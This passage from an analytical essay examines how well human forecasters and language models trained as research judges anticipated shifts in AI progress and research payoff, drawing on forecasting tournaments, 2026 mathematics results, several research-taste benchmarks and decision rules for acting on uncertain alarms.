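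All these successes are increases in the number of papers. The detector also chose COVID-19, which counted as a failure because researchers later wrote less about it, regardless of the value of what they had learned. *Forecasting novel therapeutic development in biomedical research* looks at an outcome closer to research payoff, the development of new treatments, and considers the recent growth of a cluster of papers as one possible predictor. Gracia tested something similar on 125 drug molecules, 16 of which were eventually abandoned. The early strength of the publication signal separated the survivors from the rest with an AUC of 0.496, no better than chance. Among chemically similar molecules from the same company and period, the one later abandoned tended to have had the stronger early signal.

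## Did expert forecasters see recent jumps in AI coming?

Nobody can score Gracia's sealed lists until 2029, but we can already check many other AI forecasts that people recorded in 2022 and 2025. Hindsight cannot have improved these forecasts. Most of them were about what AI systems would be able to do, which is related to research payoff but isn't the same thing.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a forecasting tournament on risks to humanity that ran from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Of the 169 participants, some were experts in fields such as AI, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes.

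Four of those outcomes were advances in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what then happened:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam in many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
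| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were too pessimistic, but the tournament was closer to one test of their foresight than to four, because all four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. At the other extreme, if the easier results always came with the hardest one, the superforecasters' figures would imply a 2.3% chance.

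The date of the gold medal also involved some luck. The olympiad is a six-problem contest for school students, and about the top 8% of contestants get gold, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*. In 2025, models from Google and OpenAI solved the same five problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) judged that none of the five was harder than problems AI could already solve, and that the sixth was far beyond any system. If one more problem had been that hard, the same models would have missed gold.

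By early July 2025, just before the contest, other forecasters had caught up. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a publicly available language model to reach gold around January 2026, according to a forecast linked on Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023). The models that reached gold in July were still experimental, but the forecast was close. It came after three years of visible progress, including the first reasoning models.

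The 2022 forecasters were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected it to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which favour such rules.

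### Errors of speed and errors of direction

A forecaster makes an error of speed when a known trend runs faster or slower than expected, and an error of direction when they are wrong about which kind of work will bring progress.

One forecast of the length of tasks AI can do had the right trend but too slow a pace. In CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator*, a talk from an MIT research centre, the speaker noted that the length of task a model completes half the time was doubling about every seven months. The speaker extended that trend and expected models to manage a full day's work in early 2027. The length was about an hour in March 2025, so the trend gives roughly seven hours by November 2026. That month the evaluator METR reported up to 27 hours, which the trend would have reached only around December 2027. METR had moved to new and harder tasks, so the comparison isn't exact.

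Misjudging the speed of progress can still lead to the wrong choice of research. In the laboratory example, B overtakes A in a little over three years if its computing needs fall by 15% a year, but in about 17 months if they fall by 30% a year. If the faster pace proved correct, a judge that had expected the slower one would recommend A for about 20 months too long, even though it knew B was improving.

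The 2022 probabilities alone don't show whether the forecasters misjudged the speed of progress or its direction. Researchers had published scaling laws two years earlier, so much of the error on the three benchmarks was probably about speed. The olympiad result is harder to classify because it came after laboratories had turned to reinforcement learning for reasoning. A forecaster who expected only larger models would have missed that change of direction, even though *STaR* had appeared a few months before the tournament.

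### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* graded the forecasts of 421 survey respondents, mostly readers of a newsletter about AI. OpenAI had already released o1, so respondents could see the new direction, and many of them expected rapid progress.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
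| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% (24% with the new model o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% (72% with o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The mathematics forecast was almost exact, and the forecasters were too optimistic on one benchmark and too pessimistic on two. This record is much better than the 2022 tournament's, though these forecasters had to look only one year ahead. It fits the economic work, where forecasters can follow a shift quite well once it is under way.

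They did worse on revenue, the measure in the table closest to what people get from AI. Part of the error came from an out-of-date starting figure, but many respondents also underestimated growth. They assumed revenue would double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the corrected starting point of about $6.4 billion, but it grew 4.8-fold.

Some well-known predictions erred in the opposite direction. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions, and only the one about an olympiad gold medal had come true. The failures included predictions that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site picks the most attention-grabbing claims, so its record is weak evidence about ordinary experts, but it's a reason not to correct for the tournament's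 underestimates by believing whoever predicts the fastest progress.

### The proofs of 2026

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Mathematicians had solved one by August 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked a new panel of experts about the other six. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts put the chance that AI would solve one of them, or substantially help solve one, at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

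One solution in 25 years is a rate of 4% a year. At that rate, the chance of anyone solving another problem would have been about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. The experts' figures for those years are close to what a forecaster would get by assuming that problems would continue to be solved at the past rate and that AI would play a part in any solution. Many of the more sceptical panellists argued from that rate, so they were forecasting from ordinary information, as the laboratory's judge did.

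On 8 September 2026, a week short of a year after the survey closed, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved one of the problems by showing that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the six. In December djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, which is 16 times the pace of the previous record of four in a year.

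Events with a 10% chance do happen, and a quarter of LEAP's experts had put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more. Some panellists lowered their figures because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, which has nothing to do with AI's abilities. But this many solutions are much harder to reconcile with the typical forecast than a single one would be.

Open forecasting sites did no better. In July 2025 traders in a small play-money market, *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, gave a 31% chance to the years up to 2029, and their central estimate was March 2034. In November 2025 Metaculus users answering a question by isinlor (2020) gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem. A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024),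 required the AI to work alone and the result to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Between November 2025 and June 2026, in the months before OpenAI's announcement, its median date moved later, from June 2035 to December 2035. Only 17 people had answered it, though, and the publication requirement adds a delay.

Specialists disagreed too. LEAP's more optimistic panellists often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians might solve a Millennium problem within a year or 18 months. He was almost right about the date, and the problem was indeed Navier–Stokes, but a rival company solved it. In June 2025 the Clay Institute's president said AI was very far from saying anything serious about such problems. A month later the mathematician Daniel Litt wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was obviously not "clearly on the horizon"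 (quoted in Willison, 2025). The proof came 16 months later. Litt had listed obstacles such as long-term planning, but allowed that some might soon disappear, or already had.

Most of these errors were about how fast AI would improve. Nearly everyone on LEAP's panel expected AI to get better at mathematics, and the experts thought a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem was more likely than not by 2040. But some panellists gave low figures because they thought language models were the wrong kind of system and that the problems needed "entirely new architectures". That was a claim about which research direction would work, and it now looks wrong. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that these took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each.

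A clearer error concerned which research would succeed. On 11 June 2026, *The million-dollar race to 'blow up' math's hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) reported new results on fluid equations. Its summary said that the results challenged AI's promise and suggested "a more human path forward". A mathematician who followed that suggestion would have had less than three months before the AI solution. In September, *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* (Howlett, 2026) reported a comparison with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997.

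### Updating after the event

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He gives the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason. He detected that progress after it had happened, then used it to make a new forecast about AI research.

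Patel argues that persistent search through many ideas should work even better in AI research than in mathematics, because AI laboratories mostly want methods that measurably work, whether or not a theory explains them. Patel also cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. But the analogy with mathematics is weak in one respect, because a computer can check a finished proof cheaply, while testing an idea for training large models may take an expensive experiment. Searching through thousands of ideas could therefore be much slower in AI research.

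The forecasts still differ widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Patel already had the mathematical results when making the new forecast, so only what happens in AI research can test it.

Experts had modestly updated their forecasts before the recent wave of results. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported that experts' forecast for AI becoming the "technology of the century" had risen from 38% to 53% in about a year. Their median date for artificial general intelligence was still 2050. Three months later, after the Navier–Stokes result, the mathematician Auffinger wrote in *Open problems, open mathematics*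 (2026) that nobody could predict where mathematics would be in even three months. Two weeks after that, OpenAI released its 372 results. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens recalled thinking that one of them, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction".

Some people who extended trends got the timing right. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, recalls that they had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched skilled forecasters on its benchmark (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville, a forecaster, had written a year earlier that the best language models still couldn't compete on social and political questions.

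### From capability to payoff

LEAP asked whether AI would help solve a Millennium problem, but not at what cost. About 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, using an estimated $10 million or more in computing and electricity, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing for each of October's results cost $100 to $1,000. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to get those 372 results, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result cost about $1,100 to $11,000. The problems differ too much to compare these costs fairly. But payoff is measured per unit of effort, and a forecast that AI will solve a hard problem is equally correct whether the solution costs $10,000 or $10 million.

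The value of solving a well-defined problem can also differ greatly between fields. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expected some uses to follow if mathematicians came to understand the ideas in them. Patel thinks mathematics is mainly about extending human understanding, so a long list of settled conjectures is worth less to mathematics than a list of working improvements is to an AI laboratory.

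Practical obstacles can also delay the benefits of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because regulation holds back uses such as driverless cars. This pattern may not hold everywhere, since companies' revenue from AI in 2025 grew faster than even optimistic forecasters expected.

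A new capability can even lower the value of the work it imitates. If AI can easily prove many conjectures, a year spent proving one by hand may be worth less than before, while a year spent choosing good questions or explaining the new proofs may be worth more. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. A doctoral student choosing a topic in September 2025 would have needed to know when AI could prove results of that kind and how much a human proof would still be worth afterwards. LEAP's question about the Millennium problems offered some help with the timing but none with the value of a human proof.

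## Can language models trained to judge research see a shift coming?

Each expert on LEAP's panel answered a handful of questions about the future of mathematics, whereas a language model can learn from the outcomes of thousands of research ideas and then judge thousands more in a day. Researchers usually test a model's judgment by giving it a research goal, such as a higher score on a set of benchmarks, and descriptions of two ideas for reaching it. The model predicts which idea will score better. The researchers know the answer from published experiments but leave the results out of the descriptions.

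High accuracy on such pairs isn't enough to show that a model can foresee a break. The model must also have no information from after the forecast origin, and the kind of idea that wins must have changed between the results it learned from and the results it predicts.

### Choosing between two ideas

Wen and colleagues built their judge from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and it picked the winner in 77% of its test pairs. The model's knowledge ended on 1 June 2024, and the researchers let its search tool retrieve only papers from before that date. Both ideas in a pair came from the same paper, typically one that compared a new method with older ones. A pair counted as correct only if the model chose the right idea whichever one it saw first.

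Before training on past pairs, GPT-4.1 got 51.9% right, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did little better with the same search tool. On a sample of 600 pairs, abstracts of older papers from the search tool lowered the untrained model's accuracy from 42% to 39% and made it favour older ideas. Summaries of the full papers raised accuracy to 53% and reduced this bias. A model that relies mainly on abstracts for past work may therefore be slow to recommend a new method.

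The researchers also compared the trained judge with 25 experts in language processing, on 45 pairs from the experts' own topics. Five experts voted on each pair, and the majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance. The judge was right on 29 (64.4%), but with so few pairs, the size of its lead is uncertain.

A smaller test used 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas, which other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours each implementing. The judge was right on 21 pairs, or 63.6%. Someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The lower accuracy may be due to chance, but published papers may also be easier to judge, because authors seldom publish a new method that did worse than existing ones.

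Research changed direction during the main test period. OpenAI released o1 three months after GPT-4.1's knowledge ended, and DeepSeek published its training method four months after that. But Wen and colleagues report one accuracy for the whole period and do not report it separately for pairs in which a previously stronger approach lost. Conference papers also describe experiments that finished months earlier, so probably few of the test papers used the new training methods.

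A model's overall accuracy can easily hide a failure to foresee reversals. Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs of approaches, and in 50 of them a shift has reversed which approach wins.

| Judge | Right on 950 ordinary pairs | Right on 50 reversed pairs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on past results | 760 | 10 | 77% |
| Foresees most reversals | 760 | 30 | 79% |
| Expects reversals too often | 665 | 30 | 69.5% |

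The first two judges differ by only two percentage points in overall accuracy, although one is three times as good as the other on the pairs that matter after a break. The third matches the better of the two on those pairs but has much lower overall accuracy. Researchers who chose a judge by overall accuracy would reject the third and have little basis for choosing between the first two.

### When the newer idea usually wins

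Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built a larger collection from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their scores on a benchmark. They made 11,488 pairs from 724 leaderboards and used 10,619 of them to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The trained model was right on 77.1% of the other 869 pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without this training. They also counted a pair as right only if the model answered correctly in both orders, so a model that guessed separately each time would score 25%.

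Despite the paper's title, its main test involves no forecasting, because Mule and colleagues split each year's ideas between the training and test sets so that both would cover the same years. A model judging two ideas from the middle of that period had already been trained on later results. If a shift had reversed the ranking of two families of methods, the training pairs would have included examples from after the shift.

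Their results also show how accurate a simple rule can be. The last column below gives the accuracy of always picking the newer idea and flipping a coin when both come from the same year.

| Which idea won | Test pairs | Trained model | Picking the newer idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newer one | 482 | 84.9% | 100% |
| The older one | 185 | 69.7% | 0% |
| Both from the same year | 202 | 65.4% | 50% |
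| All pairs | 869 | 77.1% | 67% |

The rule scores higher than GPT-5, although GPT-5 loses points whenever its answer changes with the order of the ideas. The trained model scores ten points higher than the rule and often picks the older idea correctly, so it has learned more than the age of methods. But it is clearly more accurate when the newer idea wins. The descriptions contained no dates, yet one version of the model, trained to explain its choices, sometimes gave an idea's recency as the reason it was better.

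A language model that favours newer ideas would judge research well during steady progress, and would also have picked the Transformer over the LSTM without any foresight. It would fail when an old method starts to succeed, as neural networks did in 2012. This bias seems avoidable, since Wen and colleagues found that their model was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea won.

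But their judge had other preferences. The researchers used a language model to find 289 features that might distinguish the ideas the judge liked, such as being more specialised. When the winning idea had a given feature, the judge was right 81.3% of the time on average, compared with 68.5% when it lacked that feature. A break that makes such a feature a disadvantage would produce many more pairs in which the winning idea lacks it.

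### Writing the proposals of 2026

Choosing between two ideas is easier than coming up with one. In *IdeaTaste*, AI agents searched an archive of papers dated up to December 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals. The researchers compared the proposals with papers people published from January to August 2026 in four areas, including code generation and automated research.

They scored the proposals in two ways. Citation matching measures how closely the proposals' sources overlap with those of the 2026 papers. Idea matching uses a language model to compare each 2026 paper's type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan with those of the five most similar proposals. Rarer matches count for more. Each part has a weight of −log₂(p), where p is the fraction of 2026 papers that match another 2026 paper on that part. The weight is 1 if half the papers match and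 4 if one in sixteen does.

The human baseline comes from scoring the 2026 papers against each other in the same way. On average, the agents reached about 26% of that baseline on citations and 18% on ideas. Part of this gap arises because the human authors could read papers that appeared during 2026 and the agents could not.

The agents were much better at finding problems than ways to solve them. In automated research, one group of agents using DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched the problem of 3.4% of the human papers but the approach of only 0.4%. The human papers matched each other's problems 19.1% of the time and each other's approaches 4.5% of the time. Which research pays off often depends on the approach. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, for example, everyone had the same task, and the shift was in which method solved it.

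A high score in *IdeaTaste* would still not require foreseeing a break. *IdeaTaste* also compared the 2026 papers on automated research with the 30,264 older papers in the archive. The older papers covered 10.3% of the weighted parts, almost the same as the human level of 10.5%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's sets of 300 proposals covered about 2%. Submitting the entire archive as proposals would therefore have nearly matched the human level without proposing anything new. The archive's size is an advantage, but enlarging the agents' sets of proposals by up to 17 times still left them far below that level.

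A separate analysis measured how many of the community's research directions the agents had covered, but it could not detect new directions. The researchers took its list of tasks and methods from papers published in 2025, so a method that first appeared in 2026 had no label of its own.

A proposal can also match a published paper and still not pay off. Eleven reviewers rated 192 AI proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. On average, they gave the proposals 50 out of 100 for expected success and the papers 71. Proposals unlike any 2026 paper scored lowest, which suggests that most were weak ideas rather than early signs of a new direction. But these scores are also predictions, and reviewers who hold the assumptions of 2026 might underrate an idea that will work only under later conditions.

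### Agreement with experienced researchers

When nobody has run the experiments, researchers' opinions may be the only answers available to test a model against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests models on choosing between proposals for AI safety research, and the correct choice is the one an experienced researcher preferred. Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was confident and saw a clear difference in quality.

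Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models' results could be explained by chance. With 92 pairs, guessing usually gives a score between about 40% and 60%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

Some of the failures had little to do with research judgment. Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and objected that the models could not search the web. Both the researchers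 and the models might have judged better with more time and information.

A perfect score would not demonstrate foresight either. Suppose experienced researchers had compared a proposal to use method A with one to use method B just before the cheap chips arrived. Most would have preferred A on the evidence they had, so a model that predicted the price cut and chose B would have lost a point.

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a narrower judgment, whether a proposal is sound, using 1,099 proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and labelled with reviewers' soundness scores. A shift in what research pays off need not change those labels, because a well-designed study of one topic remains well designed after another topic becomes cheaper to study. *TastyBench* tests whether models can predict how quickly papers gather citations. It found that leading models did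 this poorly, though its authors suspect that citation speed is a flawed measure of research taste.

Models do much better when they can run experiments and learn from the results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments, and a separate coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score with 2.3 times less computing (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). This skill is closer to detecting a shift than to foreseeing one. A laboratory could use it to compare A and B with little computing as soon as the new chips arrived, instead of waiting several quarters for the averages to change.

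*TasteVal* also shows that whether a trend breaks can depend on the measure. The best models' performance, measured by computing saved, doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. Sherburn found no change in the trend when performance was measured by final score, which gave a doubling time of 14.6 months throughout.

### Does accuracy fall as a judge's knowledge ages?

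If outdated knowledge made models unreliable judges of research, their accuracy should fall as the gap between training and testing grows. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-3.5, an older model whose knowledge ended in September 2021, on the same 6,000 pairs as GPT-4.1. GPT-3.5 reached only 53.7% accuracy. They suspect that both its outdated knowledge and its weaker reasoning lowered the score, but the comparison can't separate the two effects.

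Mule and colleagues tested their model on 705 pairs from outside language processing, all from 2024 or later. Its accuracy fell from 77.1% to 45.7%, but both the subject and the date had changed. On the 52 pairs in which every paper was from 2025 or later, accuracy was 53.8%, higher than for the whole set, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The new subjects may therefore explain most of the fall.

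*IdeaTaste* allows a cleaner comparison because the training data of one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, ended in March 2026. The researchers scored the model's proposals separately against papers from before and after that date. Relative to the human level for each period, idea matching was better for the earlier papers in 9 of 16 comparisons, about what chance would produce. Idea matching therefore showed no clear decline in the five months after the training data ended.

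The two oldest models in *IdeaTaste* matched more human ideas than the four newer ones. Llama 4 Scout, whose knowledge ended in August 2024, matched the most, but reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings. It could search papers up to the end of 2025, so it was not limited to what it had learned in training.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KnowMe Paper Radar*, found that adding authors' track records to a ranking tool improved its selection of papers by 3.8 points for May to August 2026, but by only 1.1 points in a sealed test on September and October. They had adjusted some of the tool's settings to known outcomes, which probably made the first figure too high, so the decline is weak evidence of a change in the field.

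A judge's gradual loss of accuracy as it ages is a different problem from a sudden break. The laboratory's judge would have stayed equally accurate for years while the price of computing held steady, then been wrong from the first quarter after it fell.

### What a model may already know

Because breaks are scarce, one could test today's models on old ones, but a model trained on later text can give the right answer without foresight. Researchers call this problem leakage. For example, if one asked a model, as if it were 2016, whether recurrent networks or attention would do better at translation, its training data would include thousands of later papers that use Transformers.

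Mule and colleagues doubt that memory explains their results, because a model would have to remember how two particular methods ranked on a particular benchmark, and untrained models did poorly on the same pairs. These are good reasons to doubt that the model memorised individual results, but a model that knows only which family of methods later became dominant could still answer many questions about a break correctly. Untrained models may have had this knowledge and still done poorly, because training on past pairs may teach a model to use what it already knew.

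Checks for leakage can go wrong. A reader of *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* pointed out that one of its figures listed Claude Haiku 4.5 as having memorised a paper from December 2025, although the model had come out in October. The model had probably made a good guess. If researchers discarded every question a model answered suspiciously well, they could also discard real foresight.

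Asking a model to ignore what happened after a certain date is unreliable, as with the systems in *BackTrend*. Using a model with a stated knowledge cutoff is better, but the people who write the test can still leak later knowledge into it. They know which ideas mattered, so they may choose only breaks that became famous, or describe the idea that eventually won in more detail than the others.

### A test locked to a date

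A reader of *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* proposed a small version of a better test. A model whose training stopped just after the release of DiffPure, a defence against attacks on image classifiers, would suggest ways to defeat DiffPure. An evaluator would compare its suggestions with DiffAttack, a later method that worked. People who had not seen the outcome could take the same test. The model couldn't have seen the outcome in training, but a successful attack on one defence isn't necessarily a lasting change in which research is productive.

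To test for breaks, researchers would also have to give the judge information about break drivers as well as ordinary information. In the laboratory example, the descriptions of A and B are the same before and after the chips arrive, so a judge given only those descriptions will give the same answer both times, and one of those answers must be wrong. The goal would also have to be results per dollar instead of the highest benchmark score, since the chips changed only the cost of a result.

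Wen and colleagues paired ideas only from the same paper because differences in set-up make comparisons between papers unfair. This is sensible for ordinary pairs, but it meant both ideas in a pair were tested under the same conditions at about the same time. A test of foresight needs to compare the same two approaches fairly under old conditions and again under new ones.

Such an experiment could have five steps:

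1. Choose breaks with known dates, and set a forecast origin perhaps a year before each.
2. Choose a comparison case for each break, in which similar news appeared but the ranking of methods stayed the same.
3. Use a model with no knowledge from after the forecast origin, and let it search only documents from before that date.
4. Give one copy of the model past results alone, and give another copy the same results plus hardware announcements, new laws and recent preprints.
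5. Ask both copies for the probability that the ranking will reverse within a set time.

If the second copy gave higher probabilities before real breaks but not before the comparison cases, the additional information would have helped it predict the breaks. If it gave higher probabilities before both, it would only have learned to predict a break whenever there is exciting news. The neural-network chips of the 1990s would make good comparison cases for the GPUs that preceded AlexNet.

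The comparison cases are also needed because, if every pair in a test had reversed, a judge could get a perfect score by always predicting the opposite of past results.

The number of breaks would limit the experiment more than the number of pairs. If cheaper computing reverses 500 comparisons at once, a judge that foresaw the price cut might get all 500 right, but it would have foreseen only one event. Suppose the judge succeeds when it gives a break a higher probability than its comparison case. A judge that guesses at random has about an 11% chance of at least five successes in six, but only about a 2% chance of at least 15 in 20, so a convincing test would need something like 20 separate breaks. To find that many, researchers would probably have to include many small reversals within subfields.

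To test whether a model could have foreseen a break that came before the first capable language models, researchers would have to train one only on old text, as Ustyuzhanin and colleagues suggest. There is less old text, so the model might fail because it is weak and not because the break was unforeseeable. Comparing it with a model of the same size, trained on an equal amount of newer text, would help distinguish these explanations.

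It would be cheaper to start with the rise of reasoning models, because GPT-4.1's stated knowledge ends three months before o1. Researchers could give it *STaR*, the papers on step checking and the success rates of models at the time, then ask whether rewarding final answers or paying people to label each step would bring larger gains. The recent record favoured step checking, so a judge that followed it would probably have chosen wrongly. Later information could still leak in, since developers may use newer material in the later stages of a model's training.

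Some evidence suggests that a model could use information about conditions, such as the price of computing. Mule and colleagues describe an audio model that leads on one sound-recognition benchmark and trails on another. Their judge correctly favoured it on the first and its rivals on the second. Adapting an answer to a stated goal in this way is similar to adapting it to a stated price of computing, but this is a single example that the researchers selected.

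Testing models on the future avoids leakage altogether. *IdeaTaste* has a public leaderboard that will compare proposals written today with papers published later. A similar record of probabilities for specific reversals would be free of hindsight, like Gracia's sealed lists. But it couldn't be used to measure foresight until enough of those reversals had happened or failed to happen.

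## What should a research judge do with an uncertain sign?

A laboratory has to choose its next projects long before such a record exists. If it gets an alarm that method B is about to overtake method A, it needs to know whether acting on alarms like this one improves its results on average, but it doesn't need to be sure that this one is right.

### When to act on an alarm

Let p be the alarm's precision, the probability that it is right. Acting on a correct alarm brings a benefit and acting on a false one has a cost, both measured against what the laboratory would have got by not acting. The average gain from acting is p × benefit − (1 − p) × cost, which is above zero when

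p > cost / (benefit + cost)

The publication alarm that Khanbayov and Kurban tested was right 27% of the time, with 52 false alarms for 19 correct ones. Acting on it is worthwhile only if the gain from acting on a correct alarm is more than 2.7 times the loss from acting on a false one. Without the alarm, someone who knows only the base rate of 13.5% would need the gain to be more than 6.4 times the loss.

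The table shows the total gain from applying the rule to the 223 topics, treating a surge in papers as if it were a rise in payoff. The unit is the loss from one wrong choice.

| Benefit of a right choice | Work on the 71 flagged topics | Work on all 223 topics |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the cost | −14 | −133 |
| 4 times the cost | 24 | −73 |
| 10 times the cost | 138 | 107 |
| 15 times the cost | 233 | 257 |

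The alarm is useful only when the gain from working on a topic that surges is between 2.7 and 12.8 times the loss from working on one that doesn't. Below that range, even topics with an alarm aren't worth working on. Above it, topics without an alarm are worth working on too, because 11 of those 152 also surged.

Suppose an equally accurate alarm indicates that the price of computing will fall by 80% a quarter from now. If the laboratory starts moving to B now and the price does fall, it saves the 90 results it would have lost by waiting for the fall. If the price stays the same, the laboratory is stuck with B for the quarter it takes to move back, and gets 80 results instead of 120. With 90 results to gain and 40 to lose, moving early is worthwhile only if the alarm is right more than 31% of the time. This alarm is right 27% of the time, so the laboratory should stay with A.

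Only 90 results can justify moving early, even if the laboratory would otherwise follow the judge with the four-quarter memory, which loses 270 results after the price falls. The laboratory can save the other 180 without any risk by continuing to use A, watching the price and starting to move on the day it falls. A precision of 13% would be enough only if all 270 results counted as the benefit of moving early.

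### Small bets and long lead times

Moving only part of the laboratory doesn't make a doubtful bet any better. If a tenth of the staff and machines move to B, the gain if the alarm is right falls from 90 results to 9, and the loss if it is wrong falls from 40 to 4. The alarm still has to be right at least 31% of the time for the move to be worthwhile. A smaller move helps only if it reduces the loss proportionally more than the gain.

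A pilot team might do that. Suppose 5% of the budget goes to a team that uses B, and the laboratory produces two fewer results a quarter at the old price as a result. If the price falls, the team can train everyone else, so the move to B takes half a quarter instead of a whole one, which saves about 45 results. If the price fall is expected next quarter, the pilot is worthwhile when the probability of the fall is above 2/45, or 4.4%. The pilot also supplies new results from B, which the judge would need to detect a reversal that doesn't appear in any price list.

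The longer the laboratory waits, the more the pilot costs. At a probability of 27%, the pilot is worth running for up to six quarters, and at 13.5% for up to three. The five past surges that Khanbayov and Kurban examined came about two years after each topic first appeared at scale. Waiting that long, or eight quarters, would be justified only if the probability were at least 36%.

Lead time also affects the benefit of a full move. If the warning comes half a quarter ahead, the laboratory can finish half of the move before the price falls, and saves 45 results instead of 90. A warning more than a quarter ahead still saves only 90, but it leaves time to look for a second sign. Suppose the second sign appears before 80% of real price falls and on 20% of other occasions, and is independent of the first. If it appears, the probability of a real fall rises from 27% to 59%, and the laboratory should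 move. If it doesn't, the probability drops to 8%.

### Judging a sign by its successes

All these calculations depend on the alarm's precision, which is easy to overestimate. In every past case that Khanbayov and Kurban examined, a surge followed within two years of a topic meeting their criteria. They warn that this is not a success rate, because they had tuned the criteria on the same cases. When they tested all 223 topics, most of their alarms were wrong.

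A sign can precede every known surge and still be wrong most of the time. A laboratory needs to know how often the sign is followed by a surge, and a collection of past surges can't show this because it leaves out the cases where the sign appeared and no surge followed.

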